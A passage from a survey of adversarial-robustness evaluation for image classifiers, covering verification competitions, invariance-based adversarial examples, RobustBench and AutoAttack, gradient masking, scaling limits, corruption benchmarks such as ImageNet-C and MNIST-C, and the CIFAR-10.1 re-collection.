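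Time is another constraint. The 2026 rules allowed 100 seconds for each of the 200 CIFAR-100 tasks, and at that rate a full test set of 10,000 images could take up to 11.6 days. One benchmark uses a large ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, but it has only 18 tasks, and some of them allow the attacker to change only one pixel.

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that finds it. The competition includes artificial tasks with hidden counterexamples, so any tool that reports a proof there probably has a bug. Rounding causes subtler problems, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round their results. In 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that worked on one machine and failed on another. In 2026, they allowed a deviation of 0.0001 in the network's outputs, but a counterexample that depended on this tolerance could no longer overturn another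 tool's proof.

Text is even harder to cover with a proof. The competition's language benchmark takes sentences, such as questions about whether a chatbot is human, and adds rewordings of each one. A language model turns the rewordings into lists of 30 numbers, and the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains all the lists. A verifier then tries to prove that a small network with 128 hidden neurons gives every point in the box the same label. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. A SQuAD model would be much harder to verify because it has to find an answer in a whole paragraph.

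### Changes that alter the digit

These proofs all guarantee that the model's label stays the same, which is useful only if the picture still shows the same thing. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this assumption in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) by looking for changes to MNIST digits that were within the budget but made people see a different digit. If the model keeps its original label, they call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example, the reverse of the ordinary kind.

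Their program started from a test image, such as an 8, and looked through the training images of other digits for a similar one. It could rotate these by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, and slant or resize them. It then moved each pixel of the original by at most ε towards its value in the best match. At ε = 0.4, a white pixel that should become black falls to 0.6, and a black pixel that should become white rises to 0.4. The old stroke is then only slightly brighter than the new one. At ε = 0.3, the values are 0.7 and 0.3, so the original digit remains much clearer.

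Tramèr and colleagues used the program to make 100 altered images for each ℓ∞ budget. They made another 100 by limiting the number of changed pixels instead of the size of each change. One researcher also altered 50 random test images by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit. Labellers agreed unanimously on 98 of 100 unaltered digits.

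| Permitted change | How the images were made | Share with a new human label |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel by up to 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.4 | By hand | 88% |
| A few pixels by any amount (median 25) | Program | 55% |

The usual MNIST budget of 0.3 is therefore safe for most digits but not all. This qualifies the argument that people can still read a digit because raised black pixels remain darker than lowered white ones. At 0.4, a person with an image editor could turn nearly every digit into another.

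Tramèr and colleagues then tested the network that Zhang and colleagues had certified at 87% for a budget of 0.4. On the 100 images from the program, the network's answer matched the original MNIST label 96% of the time and the new human label 63% of the time (the figure in the results section; the introduction gives 60%). On the 50 images made by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed among ten digits.

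### Why the proof holds and the claim fails

The proof for the certified network correctly establishes that, for 87% of test images x with label y, the network outputs y for every image within 0.4 of x. Researchers assume, when they choose the limit of 0.4, that y is the right label for all of those images. The proof does not establish this, and no calculation on the network can check it.

If the smallest change that turns a digit into another one is ε*, a network certified at a budget above ε* must misclassify the altered digit. For example, if a person can turn an 8 into a 3 with a change of 0.35, a network certified at 0.4 for that 8 must also classify the 3 as an 8. The usual score counts this as a success. If 88% of all MNIST digits can change their meaning at 0.4, as in the handmade sample, then at least 75% of digits have both a certificate and an altered version that the network misclassifies.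 The true robust accuracy would be at most 25%.

Other robust models made similar mistakes. An undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the images whose meaning the program had changed at a budget of 0.3. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network and Schott and colleagues' generative classifier with rounding agreed with people on none of these images. At 0.4, the generative classifier had a robust accuracy of 60% by the usual measure but agreed with people on only 8% of the images whose meaning had changed. This follows partly from the definitions, since a model that always keeps the original label must be wrong whenever people change theirs. But Tramèr and colleagues also found that networks they trained for larger budgets made more of these errors, and that even networks trained for a budget of only 0.1 made more of them than an undefended network.

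A network can learn a great deal of false robustness and still do well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of MNIST, whose digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white. Even unlimited digits of this kind might never include the ambiguous images that their attack produces. A network can therefore rely on features that happen to work within the dataset. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and is hard to change with a perturbation budget of 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

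They illustrate this with an artificial dataset in which the first number in each input is +1/2 or −1/2, and its sign is the true label. The second number is +1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as the first in the cleaned-up data. A classifier that uses only the second number has almost perfect robust accuracy for changes of up to 0.99. But a change of more than 1/2 can flip the sign of the first number, and therefore the true label, without changing the classifier's answer.

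This also limits what the distances measured by Yang and colleagues can show. They make a budget of 0.3 look safe on MNIST, but they were measured only between images in the dataset, which didn't include the altered digits that people relabelled. Even these distances don't guarantee that a budget of 0.4 is safe, because an attacker could make the two closest training images with different labels identical by changing each by 0.37.

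Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but those trained for robustness to large perturbations still agreed less often than an undefended network did. This training also made that robustness harder to achieve, as expected if some of it is false.

### How far the result extends

The 21% at the customary budget comes from only 100 images, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 30%. The 88% comes from 50 images, with an interval from about 76% to 95%. The difference between the two budgets is too large to be chance, at least for the images made by hand. The comparison of models is less certain, because only about 21 of the program's images changed their meaning at 0.3, and the undefended network's 33% is about seven of them. All the figures are also lower limits on how many digits can change their meaning, since a better program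 or a more skilful editor might have succeeded with others.

Tramèr and colleagues concede that MNIST can be a poor choice for studying adversarial examples. They used it because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models to resist large changes, and only a model that resists large changes can resist too many. Many researchers also regarded robust classification of MNIST as nearly solved, so it was a good dataset for testing that belief. MNIST also suited the program, which looks for similar images by comparing pixels one by one. That method makes sense for centred digits but not for most photographs.

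Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that the same problem arises on CIFAR-10 at larger budgets, though they did not test people on that dataset themselves. One group found that changes of up to 25/255 could reliably mislead human labellers, and another used changes of 32/255 to turn images gradually from one class into a different one. Some developers had already tried to train CIFAR-10 models to resist changes of 32/255, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that these models fail to respond to differences that should change the label. Both budgets are at least three times the customary 8/255, though people also mislabel some attacked CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

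On ImageNet, a change with an ℓ2 length of 19 was enough to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length was invisible. A model whose output stays the same under every change of this size would miss the pineapple, and one whose output always changes would react to the noise. The same conflict arises in any dataset with small objects, because an attacker can cover a small object with a small change.

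A different distance measure would not solve the problem in general. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a measure which always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would itself solve the classification task. With one example of each class, a program could give any new image the label of the nearest example.

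## Leaderboards and re-tests of published defences

Proofs of robustness are still out of reach for most networks, so researchers usually compare defences by attacking them. This comparison is fair only if every defence faces equally strong attacks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) therefore set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard with one standard test and a collection of defended models to download. Until then, developers of new attacks had mostly tried them on two well-known models per dataset, one of them by Mądry and colleagues. On that model for CIFAR-10, the results of the two best attacks differed by only 0.03 percentage points, so testing on it did little to show whether a new attack was an improvement.

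### How RobustBench tests a model

RobustBench has ℓ∞ tracks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with the usual perturbation budgets (8/255 for both CIFAR datasets). It also has an ℓ2 track for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5, and other tracks for common corruptions. It has no MNIST track.

Croce and colleagues admit only models that meet three conditions. The output must generally respond to tiny changes in the input, because otherwise the attacker's gradient is zero. The model must give the same answer every time it receives the same image. It must not run a search while classifying, which excludes Schott and colleagues' generative digit classifier. Defences that fail these conditions often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust, and no standard test works reliably on them. Developers must also describe their method in a public paper and share the trained model, so that the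 maintainers can test it themselves.

The standard test is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss.
2. The same attack with another loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR).
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that makes the model choose a wrong label.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It changes square patches at random positions and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error.

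Each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

The second loss makes up for a weakness of the first. A classifier computes a score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose that the three highest scores are 5, 3 and 1, and that the first belongs to the right label. If a developer multiplies all scores by 100, the predictions stay the same, but the probability of the second class drops to about e^(−200). A computer typically rounds this to zero, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss disappears with it. The DLR loss avoids the problem by dividing by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

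$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the correct label, and the loss is positive when the model is wrong. The loss is −2/4 = −0.5 for the original scores and −200/400 = −0.5 for the multiplied ones, so the attacker's gradient still points in a useful direction.

AutoAttack gave lower scores than the original papers for almost all the models that Croce and colleagues tested, but it can still overestimate robustness. One defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, and AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%. Square Attack had done much better on this model than the gradient attacks, which suggests that the gradients were misleading, so Croce and colleagues ran it from 30 random starts instead of one. Accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. The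 leaderboard also has a column for the lowest accuracy that anyone has obtained with any attack.

### The CIFAR-10 record since 2017

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen by about 28 points since Mądry and colleagues' first result:

| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Adversarial training with PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% (20 PGD steps only) |
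| 2020 | Larger network, additional photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | Better ways of varying the training images | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | Up to 50 million generated images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2023 | Changes to the network's design | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images, larger network | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2024 | MeanSparse, added to the previous model | 93.6% | 75.3% under AutoAttack, 73.1% under an adaptive attack |

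The training method has changed less than the scores. Croce and colleagues observed in 2021 that the best entries were still variants of adversarial training with PGD, improved with extra data, early stopping and weight averaging. Later gains came mainly from training on images produced by a separate generator in the style of CIFAR-10, and from larger networks that can make use of them. RobustBench does not count these images as extra data, although the 2024 model used 6,000 of them for every original training photograph.

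Schmidt and colleagues had found a gap of about 50 points between training and test images, which more data narrowed. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) measured one of the leading 2023 models at 93.4% on training images and 73.9% on test images, a gap of about 20 points.

Small gains in the table may be due to sampling error. The standard error for a robust accuracy of 75% on 10,000 test images is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 10,000) = 0.0043, or 0.43 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.85 points. The second gain of 2023, from 70.69% to 71.07%, amounts to 38 images. If, for example, exactly one of the two models was right on 600 of the images, the standard error of the difference would be about √600 ≈ 24 images, and a lead of 38 could still be chance. The 2.6-point rise in 2024 is too large to be explained by sampling error.

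### MeanSparse and masked gradients

Amini and colleagues set the highest AutoAttack score without training a new network. They modified the existing record model by adding a filter before each activation function, the step that determines which internal signals pass to the next layer. The filter uses the mean and standard deviation of each group of signals over the training images. It replaces signals close to the mean with the mean itself and leaves the rest unchanged. They reasoned that small variations around the mean carry little information about the right label, but that an attacker can exploit them.

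Suppose a signal has a mean of 0.2 and the filter replaces any value between 0.1 and 0.3 with that mean. A signal of 0.25 comes out as 0.2, and it still does if the attacker raises it to 0.29. The gradient is therefore zero and doesn't show PGD that this signal matters. But if the attacker raises the signal slightly more, to 0.31, the output jumps from 0.2 to 0.31. The weakness is still there, but the gradient no longer leads PGD to it, which researchers call gradient masking.

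Amini and colleagues acknowledged that their filter masks gradients and ran two checks on a much smaller network. The filter raised accuracy under Square Attack, which needs no gradients, from 57.4% to 60.3%. They also wrote an adaptive attack that avoided changing signals inside the flattened ranges. It lowered accuracy only from 53.9% to 53.6%, still above the 51.6% of the network without the filter. Neither check was conclusive, because Square Attack was much weaker on this network than the gradient attacks and could easily miss a weakness, while the adaptive attack still had no gradient through the flattened ranges.

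Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a different adaptive attack, removed the apparent gain. It runs the model unchanged but computes the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced the flat one, which gives the attacker a direction to follow again. RobustBench lists 73.10% for MeanSparse under PGD with BPDA, compared with 73.71% for the same network without the filter. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists 44.78% with the filter under AutoAttack but 42.25% under BPDA, just below the original network's 42.66%. On the available evidence, the original networks were therefore at least as robust, and the 75.28% is not a reliable record. Amini and colleagues also reported a rise from 59.6% to 62.1% on ImageNet, which should be treated with the same caution because it comes from the same filter.

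In April 2026, RobustBench ranked the unfiltered 2024 model first, and Wang still listed it first in June. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, but gives no reason. Two plausible reasons are the expense of training a better model and the move of many robustness researchers to language models. Someone has to propose a model before it can appear, so a better one may exist outside the leaderboard.

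Comparing such a model with the record would take some care. Wang, for example, tests on a fixed quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images and leaves out FAB, which was ineffective against the models in question. This gives scores about 0.5 points higher than on RobustBench, including for older models.

### How far more data and larger networks can go

The model at the top of the leaderboard comes from a study of how much robustness extra computing can buy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images. They used several image generators of different quality. Then they fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack, one of which has the form

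$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows, while E remains however large both become. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. The formula also predicted the results for two generators they had not used to fit it.

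The fit suggested that earlier record holders had used networks too large for their data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation as the first record of 2023, but trained a network less than a third as large on more images. It reached 71.6%, about one point higher than that record. Another network, trained on generated images alone, reached 71.7%. For their best result, they used more computation and showed the network 500 million training examples in total.

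But the formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing and perfect generated images, and that it will approach that level very slowly. Training the record model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. They conclude that researchers need better training methods and network designs rather than more computing.

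The estimate extends a curve far beyond the experiments. It also describes one family of networks with one style of adversarial training, so a different method could have a different limit. The short-term prediction is better supported, because the networks that Bartoldson and colleagues built according to the formula set new records.

### What people see in the attacked photographs

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether the images themselves could explain the missing 10%. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a commercial AI model, labelled the altered versions of those images. The people were right on about 64% of them on average, and GPT-4 on 44%. If people would also have been right on all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to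 the limit predicted for the networks.

Some of the altered photographs no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most labellers made the same mistake as the network, and many of the images clearly showed an object of the wrong class. The other invalid images were too ambiguous to recognise. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.5%.

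This extends Tramèr and colleagues' finding about MNIST to CIFAR-10 at its usual perturbation budget, so a perfect leaderboard score would be a bad sign.

The 90.5% figure is rough, however. All three people belonged to the research team, and nobody checked the assumption that they would get the other 7,371 images right. They also mislabelled some of the clean versions, so part of their error comes from how blurry 32-pixel photographs are. But the attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to confuse people might lower their accuracy further. The agreement with the predicted limit may therefore be partly a coincidence.

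The corrected score of 79.5% is also biased, because Bartoldson and colleagues looked for invalid images only among the network's errors, and removing errors could only raise the score. The 7,371 images counted as successes may include some to which the network gave the original label but people would not, as happened on MNIST.

### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on defences usually report clean and robust accuracy but rarely give the clean accuracy of a comparable undefended model. Bunzel added this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The gaps in the table are averages over all models in a track, in percentage points. A matched network has the same design as the robust one, or a similar design if Bunzel found no published score for the same design.

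| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to a matched network | Gap with exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

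The gap to the best ordinary model overstates the accuracy lost to robustness because the two models differ in more than their training method. CoCa, which has the highest ImageNet accuracy in this comparison (91.0%), was trained on billions of additional images. Bunzel also calculated the gaps without models that use additional data, but the best scores on all three datasets did not change, so the filter evidently misses some models that do.

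The matched networks are a better comparison, though more than half of the matches are approximate. Many robust models use WideResNet-70-16, for which Bunzel found no published ordinary score, so he substituted the 95.34% of a smaller relative, WideResNet-40-8. The substitute seems to be a mistake on CIFAR-100, where the top model's clean accuracy of 75.13% and stated gap of 20.21 points imply the same 95.34% baseline. That looks like a CIFAR-10 score, because another network of the same family reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The 14.0 points from exact matches are therefore more reliable than the 17.5. Some of the paper's figure captions also contradict its tables. One caption gives every robust CIFAR-10 model a clean accuracy of 64% or less, but the mean in the table is 87.5%.

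Averages over all years also include many outdated models. The ten most robust models trail the best ordinary one by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.1 on ImageNet. The smallest gap on CIFAR-10 is 4.3 points, for a system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. Take an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that gets 96% of clean images right and every attacked image wrong, and compare it with the 2024 record model, which gets 93.7% and 73.7% right. If a share q of all images comes from an attacker, the robust model makes fewer errors overall when

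$$73.7\,q > 2.3\,(1-q)$$

This holds once q exceeds about 3%. Below that, the ordinary network is more accurate, assuming all errors are equally harmful. In security, a successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake, which would lower the threshold.

### Scores on different datasets

A model with 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is not necessarily more robust than one with 60% on ImageNet, because the number of classes alone can change a score a great deal. The method that set the first record of 2023 reached 70.7% on CIFAR-10 but only 42.7% on CIFAR-100, with the same type of network, perturbation budget and image size. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many original photographs of each.

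The ImageNet budget is also half as large. Amini and colleagues tested one small CIFAR-10 network at many budgets, and its accuracy was 68.9% at 4/255, 49.1% at 8/255 and 12.0% at 16/255. Halving the usual budget from 8/255 to 4/255 therefore added almost 20 points. Image resolution also matters, in ways researchers do not yet fully understand.

The order of methods might still carry over between datasets even if the scores do not. Wang reports that three methods ranked 5th, 9th and 43rd on a CIFAR-10 leaderboard and 1st, 4th and 17th on a CIFAR-100 leaderboard. The order was the same, although one of the methods used a smaller network on CIFAR-100.

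A high rank on CIFAR-10 does not guarantee a high rank on ImageNet. The redesigned network that set the second record of 2023 ranked 4th on CIFAR-10 in the list that Amini and colleagues used, but only 12th on ImageNet. The ImageNet entries above it included Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, large networks of different designs, while the leading CIFAR-10 entries were all variants of WideResNet. This is only one method, and the networks above it on ImageNet had no entries near the top on CIFAR-10, so the two ranks don't prove that the order reverses. Testing that would require training the same set of methods on both datasets, which few groups can afford.

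### Re-tests of published defences

RobustBench's entry rules grew out of earlier re-tests, in which researchers attacked other people's defences individually. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count ten defences broken by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner in 2017, eight by Anish Athalye and others in 2018, and thirteen by Florian Tramèr and others in 2020. Such papers usually cover many defences because researchers do not consider breaking a single one enough of a contribution.

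Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that most of the defences they examined relied on some form of gradient masking. Some used an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding, which the researchers replaced with a smooth approximation, as in the later attack on MeanSparse. Others changed each image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random change was misleading for the next. The researchers got around this by averaging the gradient over many random changes. A third group of defences ran such a long computation for each image that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew without limit.

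After 2018, more developers wrote adaptive attacks against their own defences. Tramèr and others chose defences whose developers had mostly tried this, and still broke them. A developer has little reason to keep looking after several attacks have failed, whereas an outside researcher is trying to find one that succeeds. MeanSparse's developers also tried an adaptive attack, but chose one that did not address the defence's main weakness.

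Carlini and colleagues tried to collect as many different defences as possible for re-testing. They started with 612,495 papers, nearly everything that researchers had uploaded to a large public archive in ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to about 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and a language model then selected 1,652 that might describe a defence. The researchers discarded papers without public code and close variants of the same idea, which left 211. After a few hours of work per paper, most of the code still did not run properly, and they could reproduce defences from only 46 papers.

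The usual obstacles to re-testing were outdated software libraries and missing instructions for installing the code or training the model. These problems make the papers' claims hard to refute, even on small datasets, where a re-test would otherwise need little compute. Carlini and colleagues stress that such problems do not make the papers wrong.

They used the collection to find out whether language models could do the re-testing. An AI agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and it succeeded if it cut accuracy to less than half its original value. It had to run the model, make it differentiable, try a single gradient step, then extend this to many steps. The best agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on 11 of 51 implementations. Another model succeeded on 18 of 24 versions that teachers had rewritten as exercises with clean, simple code. No agent succeeded on any of the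 16 defences that used an old version of one software library. These results date from early 2025 and probably understate what current models can do. Even then, an attempt on a defence cost no more than about four dollars, so automated re-tests could become routine.

### Weak tests and easy datasets

A defence can prove less robust than reported because the original attack was too weak or because the original dataset was too easy. Researchers can tell which by changing either the attack or the dataset and keeping the other fixed. If accuracy on the same images falls sharply under a stronger attack, the original attack was too weak. In one such case, a defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 52.4% to 7.4%.

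A harder dataset would not have exposed this kind of mistake. Amini and colleagues tested MeanSparse on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and AutoAttack showed a misleading gain on all three because the filter hides the gradient whatever the image. Running one suitable attack on CIFAR-10 was more informative than running the standard attack on two more datasets.

Carlini and Wagner's 2017 re-test of detectors, which try to recognise and reject altered images, is a clearer example of a dataset effect. One type of detector compares an image's internal features with those of training images with the same label, and rejects the image if they differ too much. Some of the detectors forced attackers to make visibly larger changes to MNIST images, but gave little or no protection against the same kind of attack on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner therefore advised developers not to test defences on MNIST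 alone.

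## Corrupted and newly collected test images

Some researchers test every model on the same altered or newly collected images instead of attacking it, because the result of an attack depends on its settings. Anyone can repeat such a test and get the same score, but developers know in advance what it contains.

### Fifteen kinds of damage

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced the standard sets of corrupted images, ImageNet-C and its smaller counterpart CIFAR-10-C. A program applies fifteen types of damage, in four groups, to the test images:

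- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption type comes in five strengths, which gives 75 versions of the CIFAR-10 test set, or 750,000 images. The score is an average over all of them, so it does not measure worst-case performance.

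For CIFAR-10-C, researchers often report the plain average of the error rates. On ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich first compare the model with AlexNet, a network from 2012, because some corruptions are harder than others. If E is the error rate for corruption c at strength s, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{model}}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

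ResNet-50, a newer network, has a corruption error of 57% for brightness and 89% for frosted glass. Its fifteen values average 76.9% (the published mean is 76.7%, presumably because it uses unrounded values). ResNet-50 therefore makes about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images, but only 55% as many on clean ones.

In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) adapted the idea to digits. They started with 31 corruptions and kept 15 that made networks fail in different ways. Each has a single strength, which they set so that networks made more errors while people could still read the digit. They judged readability themselves by looking at the images. Seven corruptions, including fog and motion blur, are modified from ImageNet-C. Others rotate or shift the digit, invert a vertical stripe, draw a zigzag across the image or reduce the digit to its outline.

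### Attack-resistant networks on damaged digits

Mu and Gilmer tested an ordinary network, three adversarially trained ones and two with unusual designs. The table shows the ordinary network, an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues and the generative classifier from Schott and colleagues.

| Test images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network | Generative classifier |
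|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| Shot noise | 98.3% | 98.1% | 97.3% |
| Impulse noise | 95.2% | 57.5% | 97.1% |
| Brightness | 97.3% | 44.6% | 98.1% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 65.2% | 52.1% |
| Inverted stripe | 91.5% | 62.5% | 24.4% |
| Shifted digit | 56.3% | 53.8% | 50.2% |
| Outline only | 67.2% | 79.8% | 62.8% |
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | 90.7% | 78.8% | 81.4% |

(The published means are slightly higher because they include the clean images.)

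The adversarially trained networks made between 2.1 and 2.4 times as many errors as the ordinary one. Mu and Gilmer suggest that the cause is the thresholds such networks learn on MNIST. Brightening the whole image can raise the background above the threshold, so that it registers as ink. Another adversarially trained network classified only 10.4% of the brightened digits correctly, about the same as guessing. The networks differ in design as well as training, so the comparison is not controlled, but the pattern of failures fits this explanation.

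Mu and Gilmer cite earlier work in which adversarial training improved accuracy on the corrupted photographs in CIFAR-10-C, the opposite of its effect on corrupted MNIST digits. A researcher who tested on only one of the two datasets would therefore conclude that adversarial training helps or hurts accuracy on corrupted images depending on which one they chose.

The size of the effect on MNIST also depends on which corruptions are included and how they are averaged. Shifted digits and outlines account for 55% of the ordinary network's errors. Without these two corruptions, the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues makes four times as many errors as the ordinary one, instead of 2.3 times. Mu and Gilmer also report a relative score, which divides the accuracy a network loses under each corruption by the accuracy the ordinary network loses, then averages the ratios. Under the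 brightness corruption, the adversarially trained network loses 53.8 points and the ordinary network loses 1.9, a ratio of 28. The average of the fifteen ratios is 4.5, of which brightness contributes 1.9.

### Training for the test

Mu and Gilmer argue that fixed corruptions measure progress more reliably than adversarial attacks, because researchers keep refuting robustness claims based on attacks. This is an advantage, since a model's MNIST-C score is the same whoever measures it.

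But Mu and Gilmer's experiments show that a developer can train for a fixed test. When they trained the ordinary network further on a single corruption, its accuracy on that corruption rose to at least 98.6% each time. Training on all 31 together gave an average of 98.0%. When they trained on all but the corruption being tested, the average rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. The change varied widely between corruptions. Accuracy on shifted digits rose from 56.3% to 87.4%, while accuracy on inverted stripes fell from 91.5% to 75.4%.

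The usual rule is therefore not to train on the test corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that this rule is too weak. Many developers use data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images. Overlaying several shifted copies of an image produces an effect very like motion blur. Networks trained on these overlaid images did much better on motion blur than an ordinary network, although no training image had motion blur, while networks trained on colour changes did no better than the ordinary network.

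To measure the overlap, Mintun and colleagues took nine simple alterations and trained a CIFAR-10 network on each of the 512 possible combinations. They described an alteration t by f(t), the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network. The distance between a training scheme and a corruption c is then

$$d=\min_{a}\big\|f(a)-\overline{f(c)}\big\|$$

The study measured the distance between a training scheme and a corruption by drawing 100,000 random alterations from the scheme and taking the one closest to an average over random versions of the corruption. It used the closest alteration because a network needs only a few similar examples to learn to handle a corruption. When the training images had a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the images contained it. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, a smaller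 distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6.

They then wrote 30 new corruptions, kept the ten least like the old ones, and adjusted their strength until a network with ordinary training made about as many errors on them as on the old ones. The table gives error rates for three augmentation methods. AutoAugment uses a learned selection of alterations, AugMix chains simple alterations and overlays the results, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches.

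| Training method | CIFAR-10-C | New corruptions, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-C | New corruptions, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.0% | 27.1% | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 19.4% | 21.0% | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 11.1% | 16.0% | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0% | 23.8% | 49.3% | 56.6% |

Patch Gaussian lowered the error by 10.0 points on CIFAR-10-C but by only 3.3 points on the new corruptions. On ImageNet, its gain shrank from 8.8 points to 1.1. AugMix kept about 70% of its gain on CIFAR-10 and 60% on ImageNet, so broader augmentation brings some general robustness. Five other ImageNet models, which did not rely mainly on augmentation, did not do consistently worse on the new corruptions, so the new corruptions are probably not harder in general.

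Mintun and colleagues liken corruption robustness to an ordinary learning task in which the corruptions are the test data, so fifteen types of corruption make a tiny test set. They suggest that developers tune their methods on some types and test them on dissimilar ones. A fixed set of images makes scores reproducible, but a score can still overstate how well a model handles corruptions its developer did not anticipate.

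The gains in the same table depend heavily on the dataset. AugMix removed 59% of the errors on CIFAR-10-C but only 15% on ImageNet-C. It was also clearly better than Patch Gaussian on CIFAR-10-C, while the two did equally well on ImageNet-C. The difference may not be due to image size alone, because the experiments used different networks for the two datasets and ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes.

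### New photographs for CIFAR-10

Corrupted test sets are made by altering the old test images, which developers had consulted for almost ten years by 2018. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues therefore collected about 2,000 new images, now known as CIFAR-10.1, for *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). The original images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures filed under search keywords, and many suitable pictures were left over. Because a class can have an odd composition, they identified the 25 most common keywords for each one. The most common for airplanes, for instance, is "stealth bomber".

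One researcher then picked about 9,000 candidates following the original instructions for labellers, and a second removed unclear ones. They drew a random sample from the rest with the same mix of keywords as CIFAR-10 and discarded near-copies of existing images. They ran no classifier on the images until the set was complete, so no model could influence the selection.

All thirty models they tested did worse on the new images:

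| Model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake with Cutout (best model) | 97.1% | 93.0% |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 95.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| AlexNet | 82.0% | 68.9% |
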